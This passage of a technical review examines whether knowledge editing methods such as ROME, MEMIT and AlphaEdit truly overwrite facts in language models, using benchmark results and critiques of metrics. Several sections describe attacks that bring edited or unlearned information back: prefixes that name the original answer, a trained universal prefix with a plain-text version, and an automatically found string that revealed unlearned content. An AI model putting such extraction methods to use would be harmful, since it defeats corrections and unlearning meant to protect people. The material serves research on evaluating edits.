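*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measures the original answer's probability directly, but only on multi-hop questions, which combine the edited fact with another. On edit prompts and paraphrases, it reports only how often the new answer outranks the original.

One example in the EVOKE benchmark is an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, followed by the question of which university the founder of Microsoft attended. The original answer is Harvard, where Bill Gates studied, and the correct answer after the edit is Reed College, where Jobs studied. The edit's target, "Steve Jobs", makes no sense as an answer. EVOKE records the probabilities of all three. The table gives the results for GPT-J, a 2021 model, in percent. The last two columns are 100 minus the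 published scores.

| Method | Original answer | Correct answer | Edit target | Original at least as likely as correct | Target at least as likely as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 12.61 | 5.20 | 0.27 | 69 | 6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.35 | 8.91 | 42.51 | 27 | 74 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 10.77 | 9.40 | 3.28 | 50 | 14 |
| MEND | 12.21 | 5.67 | 3.94 | 65 | 16 |
| ROME | 3.65 | 17.96 | 41.03 | 19 | 65 |
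| MEMIT | 5.82 | 18.49 | 25.80 | 24 | 50 |

After editing with MEND, the new answer outranked the original on 96.9% of edit prompts, but the original answers to the multi-hop questions, which require reasoning from the edited fact, kept almost all their probability. A developer who looked only at efficacy, the first of these measures, would think the fact had changed.

ROME reduced the original answer's probability by more than two thirds, but its edited models still failed most of these questions because they gave the edit's target, such as "Steve Jobs", far more probability than the correct answer. The target blocked the correct answer in 65% of cases, and the original answer did so in 19%. With MEND, the proportions were almost exactly reversed. A plain accuracy score on multi-hop questions would count both kinds of failure as wrong answers without distinguishing them.

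#### A remedy that brings some of the original back

Zhang, Ye and colleagues call the surplus probability of the target "editing overfit". Their proposed remedy, LTI (Learn the Inference), constrains the edit so that the edited model processes the question as the unedited model would if the new fact were in its prompt. Adding LTI to ROME on GPT-J cut the target's probability on multi-hop questions from 41.03% to 11.12%. The probability of the correct answer stayed at about 17%, and that of the original answer rose from 3.65% to 6.43%.

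Adding LTI to MEMIT also raised the probability of the original answer, as did both combinations on GPT-2 XL, though by smaller amounts. ROME therefore appeared to remove the original answer partly because the new answer took up so much probability that little was left for anything else. When the new answer's probability fell, the original answer regained some of its own. The original answer's remaining probability is easier to interpret when evaluators report it alongside the probabilities of the new answer and of everything else.

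EVOKE is still in use. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes the same six tasks but treats only the edit prompt and paraphrases as measures of edit success. *REACT* (2025) also adopts the original-answer probability and interprets a high value as possible resistance to modification. That description only partly fits MEND, which changed the answer to the edit prompt but not the answer to a question that depends on it.

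#### Does the leftover fact cause the error?

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *KELE* that traces of the original fact cause edited models to revert to their original answers on multi-hop questions. In their example, an edit changes the president of the USA from Obama to Biden, but the model still names Michelle Obama when asked for the president's wife.

The Retain Score measures the traces of the original answer that remain after an edit. It takes the original answer's logit (the raw score a model gives a token before computing probabilities) on the edit prompt, subtracts the mean of all the logits, and divides the result by their standard deviation. The unedited GPT-J more often answered correctly on facts with higher scores, so the score does track what the model knows. Unlike a probability, however, it doesn't show how often sampling would return the original answer, because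 that also depends on how high the leading logits are.

They then edited GPT-J with ROME and grouped MQuAKE questions by Retain Score. In groups with higher scores, the edited model gave the original multi-hop answer more often and the correct one less often.

This correlation has at least two other possible explanations. Some MQuAKE questions rest on several edited facts, and Zhang, Fang and colleagues add up the Retain Scores of all of them. Questions with more edits therefore tend to have higher totals, and they are also harder because the model has to apply every edit correctly. The fame of the facts could also matter. Training text that often mentions who is president probably also often mentions who the president's wife is, so the model may recall the wife directly, without using the fact about who is president. In that case the original answer would survive even if the edit had completely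 erased that fact. Zhang, Fang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models rely on such shortcuts.

Their editing method provides a better test because it changes the traces directly. KELE uses the same kind of weight change as ROME, but adds a penalty that pushes down the original answer's logit:

penalty = max(0, D_original − D_k)

Here D_original is the original answer's logit and D_k is the k-th highest logit. The penalty is positive only while the original answer ranks above k-th place. Zhang, Fang and colleagues report that KELE substantially improves multi-hop answers on GPT-J and Llama 2, as expected if the traces cause some of the errors.

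It is less clear how many of the errors come from the leftover original answer. In the EVOKE results for ROME on the same model, the target answer blocked the correct answer more than three times as often as the original answer did. The two papers use different questions, so both accounts can be true, but those results suggest that the leftover original is a smaller problem than the target for ROME and a larger one for MEND.

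### Counting the original answer in generated text

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, check each generated answer for both the new object and the original one. Masked diffusion models fill in a row of blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right, usually beginning with the positions where their predictions are most confident. Park and Jo set the number of blanks to the number of tokens in the longer of the two objects.

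This procedure could directly give the missing figure, which is the share of edit prompts on which the model still produces the original answer. But the published scores count the new object on edit prompts and paraphrases, and the original object only on prompts about neighbouring subjects, where it is the right answer. Publishing the missing figure would require no further runs of the model.

Their analysis of failures does narrow down where the original answer could remain. They adapted MEMIT to LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, and edited 200 facts at each target length. Efficacy was 92% for one-token targets and about 27% for four-token targets. They then divided the failed answers into those with at least one target token in the right place and those with none.

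| Target length | Failed edits out of 200 | Partly right | No target token in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 81 | 60 | 21 |
| 3 tokens | 135 | 85 | 50 |
| 4 tokens | 147 | 88 | 59 |

The counts are calculated from the percentages that Park and Jo report. Most failures were fragments of the new answer. When the target was "trance", for instance, LLaDA wrote "dance" once and "trit" another time, neither of which is the original answer. If the original shares no token with the target in the same position, it can appear only among the failures in the last column, which make up 10% to 30% of all edits. If the two do share a token, as the names of two institutes of technology would, an answer that looks partly right may be the original.

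A count of original answers would also need a baseline from before the edit. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the unedited LLaDA produced CounterFact's recorded answer only 18% of the time. If it does no better on the edited facts, the recorded answer will be missing from most outputs after an edit because it was already missing before. The outputs are also too short to show whether a model would add the original answer after giving the new one.

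### Third answers after an edit is lost

If an edit only covered up the original answer, destroying the edit should bring that answer back. Cheng and colleagues examined edited models' answers by hand before and after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, and found that the original answer didn't always return.

| Fact | Before the edit | Target | After the edit | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
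| City where Laurent Cars was employed | Paris | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | London |
| Family of Ramalinaceae | Lamiales | Lecanorales | Lecanorales | Ramalinaceae |
| Origin of *Savdhaan India* | India | Poland | Poland | India |
| Mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux | French | English | United States | English |
| Native language of Symeon of Polotsk | Russian | French | Russian | French |

In each of the first three rows, fine-tuning erased a successful edit. One model returned to its original answer, one named a different city, and one repeated the name in the question. Cheng and colleagues write that models often fall back on a more common word of the same kind, such as "London". They don't report how often this happens, and three examples are too few to estimate it.

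The examples also lack a control. Fine-tuning changes unedited models too, so a model that was fine-tuned but never edited might also have placed Laurent Cars in London. Without that model's answer, we can't tell whether the edit contributed to the loss of "Paris".

A model that outputs "London" after an edit may still assign "Paris" nearly as high a probability, since a single output doesn't show how the other answers rank. The outranking scores are consistent with this possibility, because full fine-tuning made the AlphaEdit-edited GPT-2 XL rank original answers above new ones again. An original answer can outrank the new one even when a third answer is more probable than both.

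The last two rows show that a wrong greedy answer can also hide a nearly successful edit. The edited model gave "United States" as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, so the edit appeared to have failed completely, but after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks the model gave the new answer, "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that other edits in the same batch had suppressed "English" and that fine-tuning removed the conflict. The fine-tuning data did not teach the model this fact, so the edit must have raised the probability of "English" without making it the most likely answer.

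### How much residual probability is acceptable

Even an edit that completely overwrote a fact would leave some probability on the original answer. A language model computes its probabilities with a function that gives every token a positive value, so a model that had never seen the original fact would also give the original answer some probability.

Even after a perfect edit, the original answer may be much more probable than a random word. Danielle Darrieux has a French name, so a model that has no other information about her should still give "French" a higher probability than "Finnish" as her language. A fair baseline is the probability that the model assigns to the same answer for comparable people it has no information about. Only probability above that baseline is a trace of the old fact.

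An edit that reduced the original answer's probability to zero in every context would make the model worse, because that answer is still correct for some questions. For example, a model edited to output Biden as president should still output Obama when asked who was president in 2012. Zhang, Fang and colleagues designed KELE's penalty to switch off once the original answer drops out of the top k, because suppressing it further might damage other knowledge.

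How much harm the remaining probability does depends on the fact and on how people use the model. At a temperature of 1, the two-answer shares in the table of margins would mean about 50,000 original answers per million requests for UltraEdit, about 280 for RLEdit and fewer than one for AlphaEdit. A company that has corrected the address of its head office could tolerate 280 original answers per million. If the edit was meant to stop the model from giving out someone's home address, even one original answer would be a failure, and a user who wanted the address could keep asking until it appeared.

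## Testing only the prompt that was used for the edit

Efficacy is measured only on the prompt used for the edit, where the edit is most likely to look successful. The original answer can become very unlikely on that prompt and still be the most likely answer on another. For example, "French" may have almost no probability after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", but the model may still answer "French" when someone asks about her first language in a conversation about French cinema.

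### The edit prompt is the training example

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, write out the loss that MEMIT minimises when it searches for a value vector v:

(1/N) Σⱼ −log P(new answer | xⱼ + p; v) + penalty

Here p is the edit prompt, each of the N texts xⱼ is a short opening placed before it, and the penalty limits changes to the model's general representation of the subject. The first term shrinks as the probability of the new answer after p approaches 1. An efficacy test gives the model p and checks for the new answer, so it measures how well the optimization worked on its training example.

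The openings add some variety, but MEMIT builds them from a few common words such as "The", "Therefore" and "Because". Park and colleagues argue that such texts have little influence on the fact being edited.

An edit that fails on the edit prompt has failed outright, but a model can score high on that prompt by learning to complete a string without learning the fact. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this problem in models edited with whole passages. When researchers later ask about a fact without the text that came before it in the passage, the model often can't recall it. Putting that text back in front of the question restores much of the recall, especially for facts late in the passage.

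### An edit that works on six wordings out of ten

Suppose an evaluator writes ten prompts for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, including the edit prompt. The edited model outputs "English" for the edit prompt and five others, and "French" for the remaining four. Efficacy for this edit is 100% because it is measured only on the edit prompt. If every edit in a benchmark behaved the same way, efficacy would still be 100%, even though the model would give the original answer to four of the ten prompts for each fact.

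Benchmarks add one or two paraphrases per edit to catch this. If the evaluator picked one of the nine other wordings at random, the example edit would have a 5/9, or 56%, chance of passing. If the evaluator picked two, the chance of passing both would be 5/9 × 4/8, or 28%. Averaged over many edits, random paraphrases would therefore give a fair estimate of how often a reworded question works.

A benchmark's paraphrases usually keep the subject's full name and ask for the relation in a short, direct way, like QAEdit's "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", so they aren't a random sample of what people write. If all the paraphrases use wordings that the edited model answers correctly, the score is 100% even if it fails on others.

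With locate-then-edit methods, some paraphrases can't test the lookup that the edit changed. In a model that reads from left to right, the internal state at the subject's last token depends only on the text up to that token. "Danielle Darrieux grew up speaking" and "Danielle Darrieux's native language is" therefore produce the same key and get the same value from the edited matrix. The two prompts differ only in what later layers do with that value. Text placed before the name does change the key.

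The free-generation results of Yang and colleagues fit this account. Average success across their 17 combinations of model and method fell from 43.8% on the edit prompt to 40.0% on the paraphrase for zsRE, and from 38.9% to 35.1% for QAEdit. On CounterFact, whose paraphrases begin with an unrelated sentence, it fell from 55.7% to 28.3%. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but rewording alone seems to reduce success much less than adding text before the question.

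An average over paraphrases also doesn't show how the failures are distributed across edits. A score of 56% could mean that 56% of the edits work on every wording and the rest on none, or that every edit fails on 44% of wordings. In the second case, a user who kept rephrasing could get around any edit. CounterFact has two paraphrases per edit, so an evaluator can roughly check which case applies by counting the edits that pass both. That share would be 56% in the first case and 28% if every edit behaved like the example edit.

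### Adding one line of instructions

Yang and colleagues added the instruction line from their main test to the prompt and kept everything else fixed, including teacher forcing and the token match ratio. The instruction has nothing to do with the edited fact and doesn't favour the original answer, yet GRACE's score fell from 0.998 to 0.412 and ROME's from 0.985 to 0.930. They note that such instructions usually improve the answers of the unedited Llama-3-8b.

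ROME's loss of 5.5 percentage points understates the damage because the scoring gives partial credit. The table shows how many points each method loses because of the instruction when the same experiment is scored more strictly, again with answers cut at the target's length.

| Scoring held fixed | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, match ratio | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 58.6 | 7.0 |
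| Free decoding, match ratio | 20.0 | 11.6 | 14.3 | 96.0 | 17.3 |
| Free decoding, LLM judge | 24.9 | 17.1 | 18.2 | 98.9 | 21.8 |

One routine line undoes about a sixth of ROME's edits and a quarter of FT-M's, according to a judge who reads only the start of the answer.

These losses show that the new answer was tied to the prompt's wording. Whether the original answer came back is unknown, because the judge didn't check for it.

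### Prefixes that name the original answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, did look for the original answer. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the original when a particular text comes first. In their example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. They built three kinds of prefix:

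- up to three sentences of the Wikipedia summary of the original answer, in this case of Joe Biden
- the original answer repeated several times
- a question containing the whole original fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

They report OM, the share of prefixed prompts to which the model responds with the original answer, and OP, the share on which the original answer is more probable than the new one. The table gives OM, in percent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on facts from CounterFact. PMET is a relative of MEMIT, r-ROME is a corrected version of ROME, and FT is constrained fine-tuning. Efficacy differs slightly between the three groups of test cases, so the table gives the lowest value.

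| Method | Efficacy | Wikipedia prefix | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 100 | 49.45 | 30.68 | 29.07 |
| MEND | 98.31 | 35.16 | 34.47 | 33.73 |
| ROME | 100 | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| r-ROME | 96.61 | 54.95 | 64.39 | 40.48 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| PMET | 94.92 | 70.33 | 66.67 | 39.29 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |

AlphaEdit has perfect efficacy, yet the model returned the original answer in 72.53% of cases after the Wikipedia prefix and in 34.52% after the question. Efficacy measures how often the new answer outranks the original, while OP measures how often the original outranks the new answer on the prefixed prompts. With the Wikipedia prefix, AlphaEdit's OP is 73.62%, so the new answer stayed ahead in only about 26% of cases. Both metrics use the same comparison, so a change of scoring rule can't explain the gap.

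The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, show the same weakness, but the pattern differs across prefixes and methods, and no method was consistently safe. The question was the most effective of the three prefixes against ROME on both models, at 64.20% and 68.48%. MEMIT resisted the prefixes fairly well on the smaller Qwen model, with OM between 31% and 37%, but was among the worst on the larger one, at 66% to 79%.

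OM and OP are usually close on CounterFact but can differ widely on zsRE. With AlphaEdit on the larger Qwen model, the Wikipedia prefix made the original answer outrank the new one in 90.91% of cases (OP), but the model responded with the original answer in 27.27% (OM). In the other cases it said something else, so OM alone would not show how often the new answer had dropped below the original.

### How the test cases were chosen

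The percentages don't apply to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues selected test cases in which the edit had failed. They first kept facts that the unedited model answered correctly, so there was always an original answer to overwrite. They then edited the model with ROME and kept only the cases in which a prefix brought the original answer back. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and combined the three sets.

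For those three methods, the rate over all known facts is the published rate multiplied by the share of facts that passed the filter. If a fifth had passed, ROME's 55% would become 11%. Xie and colleagues report neither that share nor the number of facts they started from. Their CounterFact set has 1,011 cases in total.

The groups are also small. All seven OM figures for the Wikipedia prefix on Llama are consistent with a group of 91 prompts. If so, AlphaEdit's 72.53% is 66 out of 91, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

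Because the filter kept only cases that reverted under at least one of ROME, MEMIT and MEND, the reversion rates also indicate how often the methods failed on the same cases. For the question prefix on Llama, the three rates add up to 109%. If the published test used the same settings as the filter, at least nine in ten cases reverted under exactly one method. Few of these facts therefore resisted overwriting in general, and whether the original answer returned depended on how the particular method made the edit. For the Wikipedia prefix, the rates add up to 143%, so more cases reverted under more than one method.

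AlphaEdit's results are more informative than ROME's because AlphaEdit was not used in the selection. It still failed on cases collected because older methods had failed on them, and with the Wikipedia and repetition prefixes it failed more often than the methods used to select the cases.

### Recall or copying?

Language models tend to reuse words from their context. After "French French French French", a model might continue with "French" regardless of what it has stored about Danielle Darrieux. If so, the repetition test would count this as a reversion even if the edit had completely removed the original fact.

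Xie and colleagues looked inside the edited models to find out where the original answer came from. They mainly used the logit lens, which converts an internal state from the middle of the model into word probabilities as if it were the final state.

1. They ran the model once on the plain prompt and once with the prefix, then copied single internal states from the second run into the first. States at the last position of the prompt, taken from later layers, were enough to push the original answer above the new one.
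2. They used the logit lens to compare what entered and left each component at that position. The feed-forward blocks lowered the original answer's probability, while some later attention modules raised it. When they set the output of those modules to zero, the original no longer overtook the new answer.
3. Each attention module consists of many heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one. Xie and colleagues picked out the heads whose output gave the original answer a probability above 0.1 and switched them off. For Llama edited with ROME, this cut the original answer's final probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%.
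4. They split each head's output matrix into separate directions (its singular vectors) and kept the few that contributed most to the original answer. In one head, the top 5% of directions were enough to place the original answer among the five most likely words in 64% of cases, compared with 5% for the new answer. Removing such directions from the heads lowered the original answer's probability by about 9 points.

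The experiments show that these heads partly cause the reversion. Across three models and two editing methods, switching them off lowered the original answer's probability by 16 to 25 points, but the original answer was still more probable than the new one every time.

The four steps don't answer the copying objection, because a head that copied "French" from the prefix to the end of the prompt would pass all of them. Its output would favour the original answer, and removing it would make that answer less likely. Another of Xie and colleagues' results fits copying slightly better. At the subject's last token, where the edit takes effect, the original answer ranked below the new one throughout the earlier layers. The prefix weakened the new answer there without bringing the original back.

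A prefix naming a third answer would help separate the two explanations. If "Is Finnish the language of Danielle Darrieux?" made the edited model say "Finnish" as often as the matching question about French made it say "French", copying would be enough to explain the result. If the model said "French" more often, that would suggest that some of the original fact remains in the weights. Xie and colleagues don't report such a test.

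Their best evidence against pure copying comes from a related experiment on unlearning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to stop giving certain information, then searched automatically for a string that made the model reveal it again. Such a string need not contain the answer, so the model may not be copying it from the prompt. Later attention heads carried the answer here too, and removing the strongest 10% of their directions reduced the answer's probability from 54% to 29%. But the experiment covers 50 questions and uses a different way of changing the model, so it shows at most that heads of this kind can carry information stored in the weights.

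Another way to avoid the problem is to cast doubt on the new answer without naming the original. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses two test prompts from Ma and colleagues (2024). The first states the new answer, calls it a contradiction and asks for the correct one. The second also restates the original fact and affirms it. Only the first rules out copying, because a model that responds with the original answer, "French", cannot have copied it from the prompt.

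### Contexts that only hint at the original answer

Park and colleagues built a much larger test, CHED, which includes contexts that don't mention the original answer. They started from CounterFact and used the database Wikidata to find entities directly linked to each fact's subject, original answer or new answer. They chose up to five rare, closely related words for each and had GPT-4o mini write a sentence of at most 20 words using each word. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence is about FIBA, basketball's international federation. The sentences had to leave out the subject and both answers, except when the related word contained one of them. A second set of sentences names the subject or one of the answers outright.

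They count an edit as successful only if the model's response, which can be up to 50 tokens long, includes the new answer and never mentions the original. The table gives success rates in percent after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. EMMET is another relative of MEMIT, and CoRE is Park and colleagues' own method.

| Method | No context | Names original | Names new | Related to original | Related to new |
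|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 1.3 | 0.4 | 40.1 | 0.9 | 13.0 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 93.6 | 72.7 | 88.0 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 36.0 | 85.2 | 57.6 | 76.3 |
| FT-M | 73.7 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 78.0 | 95.3 | 90.5 | 93.4 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 55.4 | 95.1 | 83.1 | 93.2 |

Adding a sentence that names the original answer halves MEMIT's success rate, and adding one that only hints at it lowers the rate by 18 points. Park and colleagues didn't filter these cases for reversion, so their figures, unlike Xie and colleagues', are rates over a whole set of edits. But they chose the words to be distracting. In a preliminary test, sentences built on common related words lowered MEMIT's score only from 90.9% to 88.0%.

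EMMET appeared robust, but the edited model's average on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9 to 7.4, so it may have kept giving the new answer partly because it had lost much of its general ability. CoRE does better because, during the edit, it puts sentences that name the subject and both answers before the edit prompt and penalises differences between the resulting internal states. The average on the ability tests after CoRE was 47.6, about the same as after MEMIT. But because CoRE trains on sentences that name the original answer, the column for such sentences again tests an edit on text close to its training examples.

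#### What the unedited model reveals about copying

The first row of the table shows how mentioning a false answer affects the model without any edit. The unedited Llama almost never gives a false answer, such as that Michael Jordan plays soccer, but it does so 40.1% of the time after a sentence that mentions that answer. No edit has put these answers into its weights, so they must come from the context. The next table compares this effect with the losses of the MEMIT-edited models, in percentage points, and adds Park and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

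| Model | The sentence | Unedited model: gain for the false answer | MEMIT: loss of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | names the competing answer | 38.8 | 44.5 |
| Llama | hints at it | 11.7 | 18.2 |
| Mistral | names the competing answer | 31.6 | 36.0 |
| Mistral | hints at it | 10.7 | 15.5 |

The edited models are only slightly more suggestible than the unedited ones, and even that difference may come from the strict rule. An edited model fails if it mentions the original answer anywhere, while the unedited model counts as swayed only if it gives the false answer and never mentions the true one. Most of the effect of adding a sentence that names the original answer could therefore be copying. Hints work similarly, since "FIBA" makes "basketball" more likely in the text that follows, even for an athlete the model has no information about.

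The unedited models were swayed just as easily, which weakens the tests as evidence that the original fact survived. The comparison doesn't show that the fact is gone, since those models' knowledge was intact. The tests still count as evidence against single-prompt efficacy, because a user who mentions FIBA and then asks about Michael Jordan gets the wrong sport either way.

#### Random words and longer replies

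As a control, Park and colleagues replaced the related words with random ones, or the whole sentence with an unrelated one. They counted only the first 10 tokens of the reply. When the text simply preceded the edit prompt, MEMIT scored 86.5% with sentences hinting at the original answer, 88.2% with random words and 92.4% with unrelated sentences, so it made little difference whether the words were related or random. When the same text came as a message from the user, the scores were 73.9%, 85.2% and 87.4%. A hint at the original answer therefore lowers the score most in a chat, which is how most people use these models.

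On the same sentences, MEMIT scored 86.5% over 10 tokens but only 72.7% over 50. The longer reply still contains any new answer given in the first 10 tokens, so a success can become a failure only if the model goes on to mention the original answer. If the two tests used the same edits, this happened between the 11th and 50th token in at least 13.8% of cases.

Some of these mentions are harmless because the old and new answers can both be true. After an edit that made English the language people in Colombia understand, the model completed the prompt with "English" and then added that the official language is Spanish. Other replies contradict the edit more directly. After an edit that moved Melilla, a Spanish city on the North African coast, to Europe, the model wrote "Europe" and then called Melilla the northernmost city in Africa. Park and colleagues' rule counts both replies as failures,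 so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the model reverts to the original fact.

### One prefix for every fact

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest reply to the copying objection. It trains a single prefix meant to bring back the original answer to any edited fact. Since the same prefix goes before every question, it can't contain the particular answer to each.

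The prefix consists of 16 artificial word vectors. Baser and colleagues adjusted them on 1,000 edited CounterFact facts until the original answers became likely and the new ones unlikely, without changing the model's weights. They then tried the prefix on 1,000 others. They tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three related methods, all with an efficacy between 0.85 and 0.97. On average, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction in 80.07% of cases. Prefixes trained against one editing method also worked against the others, with 74% to 83% recovery.

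The prefix could work partly by helping the model guess. CounterFact uses the same objects for many subjects, so a prefix trained on 1,000 original answers carries some information about which answers are common, and a French name is a clue to a French mother tongue. The same prefixes also improved unedited models. An LLM judge accepted 52.8% of unedited Llama's answers without a prefix and 62.9% to 77.3% with one. Baser and colleagues take this as a sign that the models contain more knowledge than their usual answers show, but a prefix that encourages short, typical answers would have a similar effect. Still, such guesses seem unlikely to match the unedited model's first choice four times in five.

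Baser and colleagues' internal measurements suggest why the prefix works. A MEMIT edit acts on a prompt through Δk, the weight change Δ multiplied by the subject's key k. With the prefix, the size of Δk fell by 82% on GPT-2 XL, 87% on GPT-J and 64% on Llama. The prefix changed the keys so that the edit contributed much less, and the model came closer to answering from its old weights. But Δk shrank about as much for facts that the prefix failed to restore, so this can't be the whole explanation, and they don't claim to have found the cause.

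They also searched for a version made of ordinary text, which restored the original top prediction in 49.0% of cases. Finding the text requires access to the model's internals and a collection of edited facts whose original answers are known. But anyone who has the text can paste it in front of a question without needing either, and on these models that would bring back the original answer for about half of the edits.

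## Tests that repeating the new answer does not pass

An edited model could answer "English" to every question about Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, however worded, and pass every free-generation test even if the edit only linked her name to one word. The editing objective requires little more, since it only raises the probability of the new answer after text that contains the subject. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Memorization* that editing bare answers into models often produces such superficial updates in medicine, and that using explanations written by the model as editing targets generalizes better.

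Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, compare editing with an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which faint noise makes the classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. The attack and the edit both look for a small change that produces a chosen output, and the attack succeeds although nothing in the picture looks like a gibbon. (The 2026 study of edit locality, whose first two authors are also named Liu and Xu, is a different paper.)

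A test can rule out mere repetition if the correct reply is something other than the new answer. The model may have to pick a letter, write "true" or "false", or complete a negated sentence for which the new answer is wrong. Unedited models also make mistakes in these formats, so a low score is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score on the same test.

### Choosing between the original and the new answer

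Gu and colleagues give the model a question with two options, its original answer and the new one, and ask it to reply with only the letter. A second version adds an option for being uncertain. In their example of what they call surface compliance, an edited model wrote the new answer, "DC Universe", when asked which fictional universe Superman belongs to, but chose its original answer, "New Gods", when given both options.

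The table compares free generation with the choice test for 1,000 zsRE facts and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Writes the new answer (exact match) | Writes the new answer (LLM judge) | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

With RLEdit, the model wrote the exact target for 72.5% of the facts but chose it for 41.9%, so at least 30.6% of the facts are cases of surface compliance, where the model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it. For UltraEdit, the minimum is 21.2%. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the new answer about as often as it wrote it, but the same facts may not have passed both tests, so up to 20.6% could still be cases of surface compliance.

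The gap depends partly on the grader. The unedited model scores almost the same with the judge as in the choice test, so the gains are easy to compare. AlphaEdit gained 50.4 points with the judge and 45.7 in the choice test. RLEdit gained 24.9 and 8.2 points, and UltraEdit gained 22.6 and 3.6. RLEdit's small gain in the choice test is more surprising because its average likelihood margin strongly favoured the new answer.

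Rewording alone doesn't explain the gap. On paraphrases, the model edited with RLEdit still wrote the exact target 64.8% of the time and the one edited with UltraEdit 49.2%, both well above their scores in the choice test.

#### How steady the baseline is

Gu and colleagues also gave the unedited model three variants of the two-option prompt. On average, it chose the new answer 40.7% of the time when that option came first and 38.4% when it came second. The order of the options therefore matters little, but both averages are well above the 33.7% in the main results. Rewording the instructions can evidently change the score by five to seven points, which is more than UltraEdit's gain and almost as much as RLEdit's, so UltraEdit's 37.3% is poor evidence that the edits changed the model's choices.

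It is odd that an unedited model chooses the new answer a third of the time, because Gu and colleagues tried to keep only facts for which the model consistently gave a different answer. They had the model write passages supporting its original answer, gave it those passages and asked the question again. They kept the fact if the answer stayed the same.

The paper's own example shows how easy this check is to pass. It asks who discovered 14 Irene, an asteroid that John Russell Hind found in 1851. The model's original answer was "Aubert", and its supporting passage describes 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years. A model that reads this passage and repeats "Aubert" has shown that it can copy a name from a text, and the name was probably a guess. For facts like this one, the original answer was never firmly stored, so choosing it after an edit is weak evidence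 that old knowledge survived.

#### Why AlphaEdit might do better

RLEdit and UltraEdit changed the same weight matrices, in layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8. An early change has more layers after it that can use the new information, whether the task is to write a word or to pick a letter, while a late change may act more directly on the next word. This would explain the results, but so would other differences between the methods. Running one method at both locations would test whether the location of the change is responsible.

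The choice test rules out parroting, but a good score on it also doesn't prove that the model has learned the fact. The new answer is printed beside one of the letters, so if the edit linked "Danielle Darrieux" to "English", that link could help the model pick the option containing "English" even if it ignored the words "mother tongue".

### Passages that support one answer or another

Gu and colleagues then put passages of about 60 words in front of the question. Some supported the original answer, some the new one, and some a third answer that was not among the options. The table shows how often the model chose the new answer, in percent.

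| Model | No passage | Passage for the original | Passage for the new answer | Passage for a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

A passage supporting the original answer lowered AlphaEdit's score from 79.4% to 5.9%. The original fact may still have been in the weights and the passage may have brought it out, as the prefixes of Xie and colleagues seemed to do. But the model could also have copied the answer from the passage, as it could have with the CHED sentences, since a passage supporting the new answer raised the unedited model's score from 33.7% to 88.5%. The prompt also includes an instruction to use the information given, which Llama mostly follows.

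AlphaEdit's 5.9% is also lower than the unedited model's 14.0%. The unedited model still had all of its original knowledge, so leftover knowledge alone can't make an edited model choose the original answer more often than the unedited one does. Gu and colleagues suggest that editing works mainly by weakening the influence of the original weights, which makes the model more likely to follow any text it is given. The results with passages supporting the new answer fit this explanation but add only slight support, because all four models were already close to 90%.

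The passages for a third answer are the more informative test because they support neither option, so the model can't choose a letter by copying from the passage. The unedited model's score barely changed, but AlphaEdit's fell by 25.8 points to 53.6%, which is about chance. When the model could also answer that it was uncertain, it did so much more often after these passages. The new answer had lost its advantage, but the rise in uncertainty is weak evidence that the original answer had regained it.

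Even passages on unrelated subjects, such as a country house in Scotland, cut the unedited model's score from 33.7% to 17.6%, RLEdit's from 41.9% to 21.9% and UltraEdit's from 37.3% to 20.0%. Gu and colleagues report that AlphaEdit stayed far above the unedited model with these passages, and they take this as a sign of a successful edit. But if unrelated text can nearly halve an unedited model's score, the single letter a model picks is a noisy measure of what it has stored.

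### Editing the same facts three times

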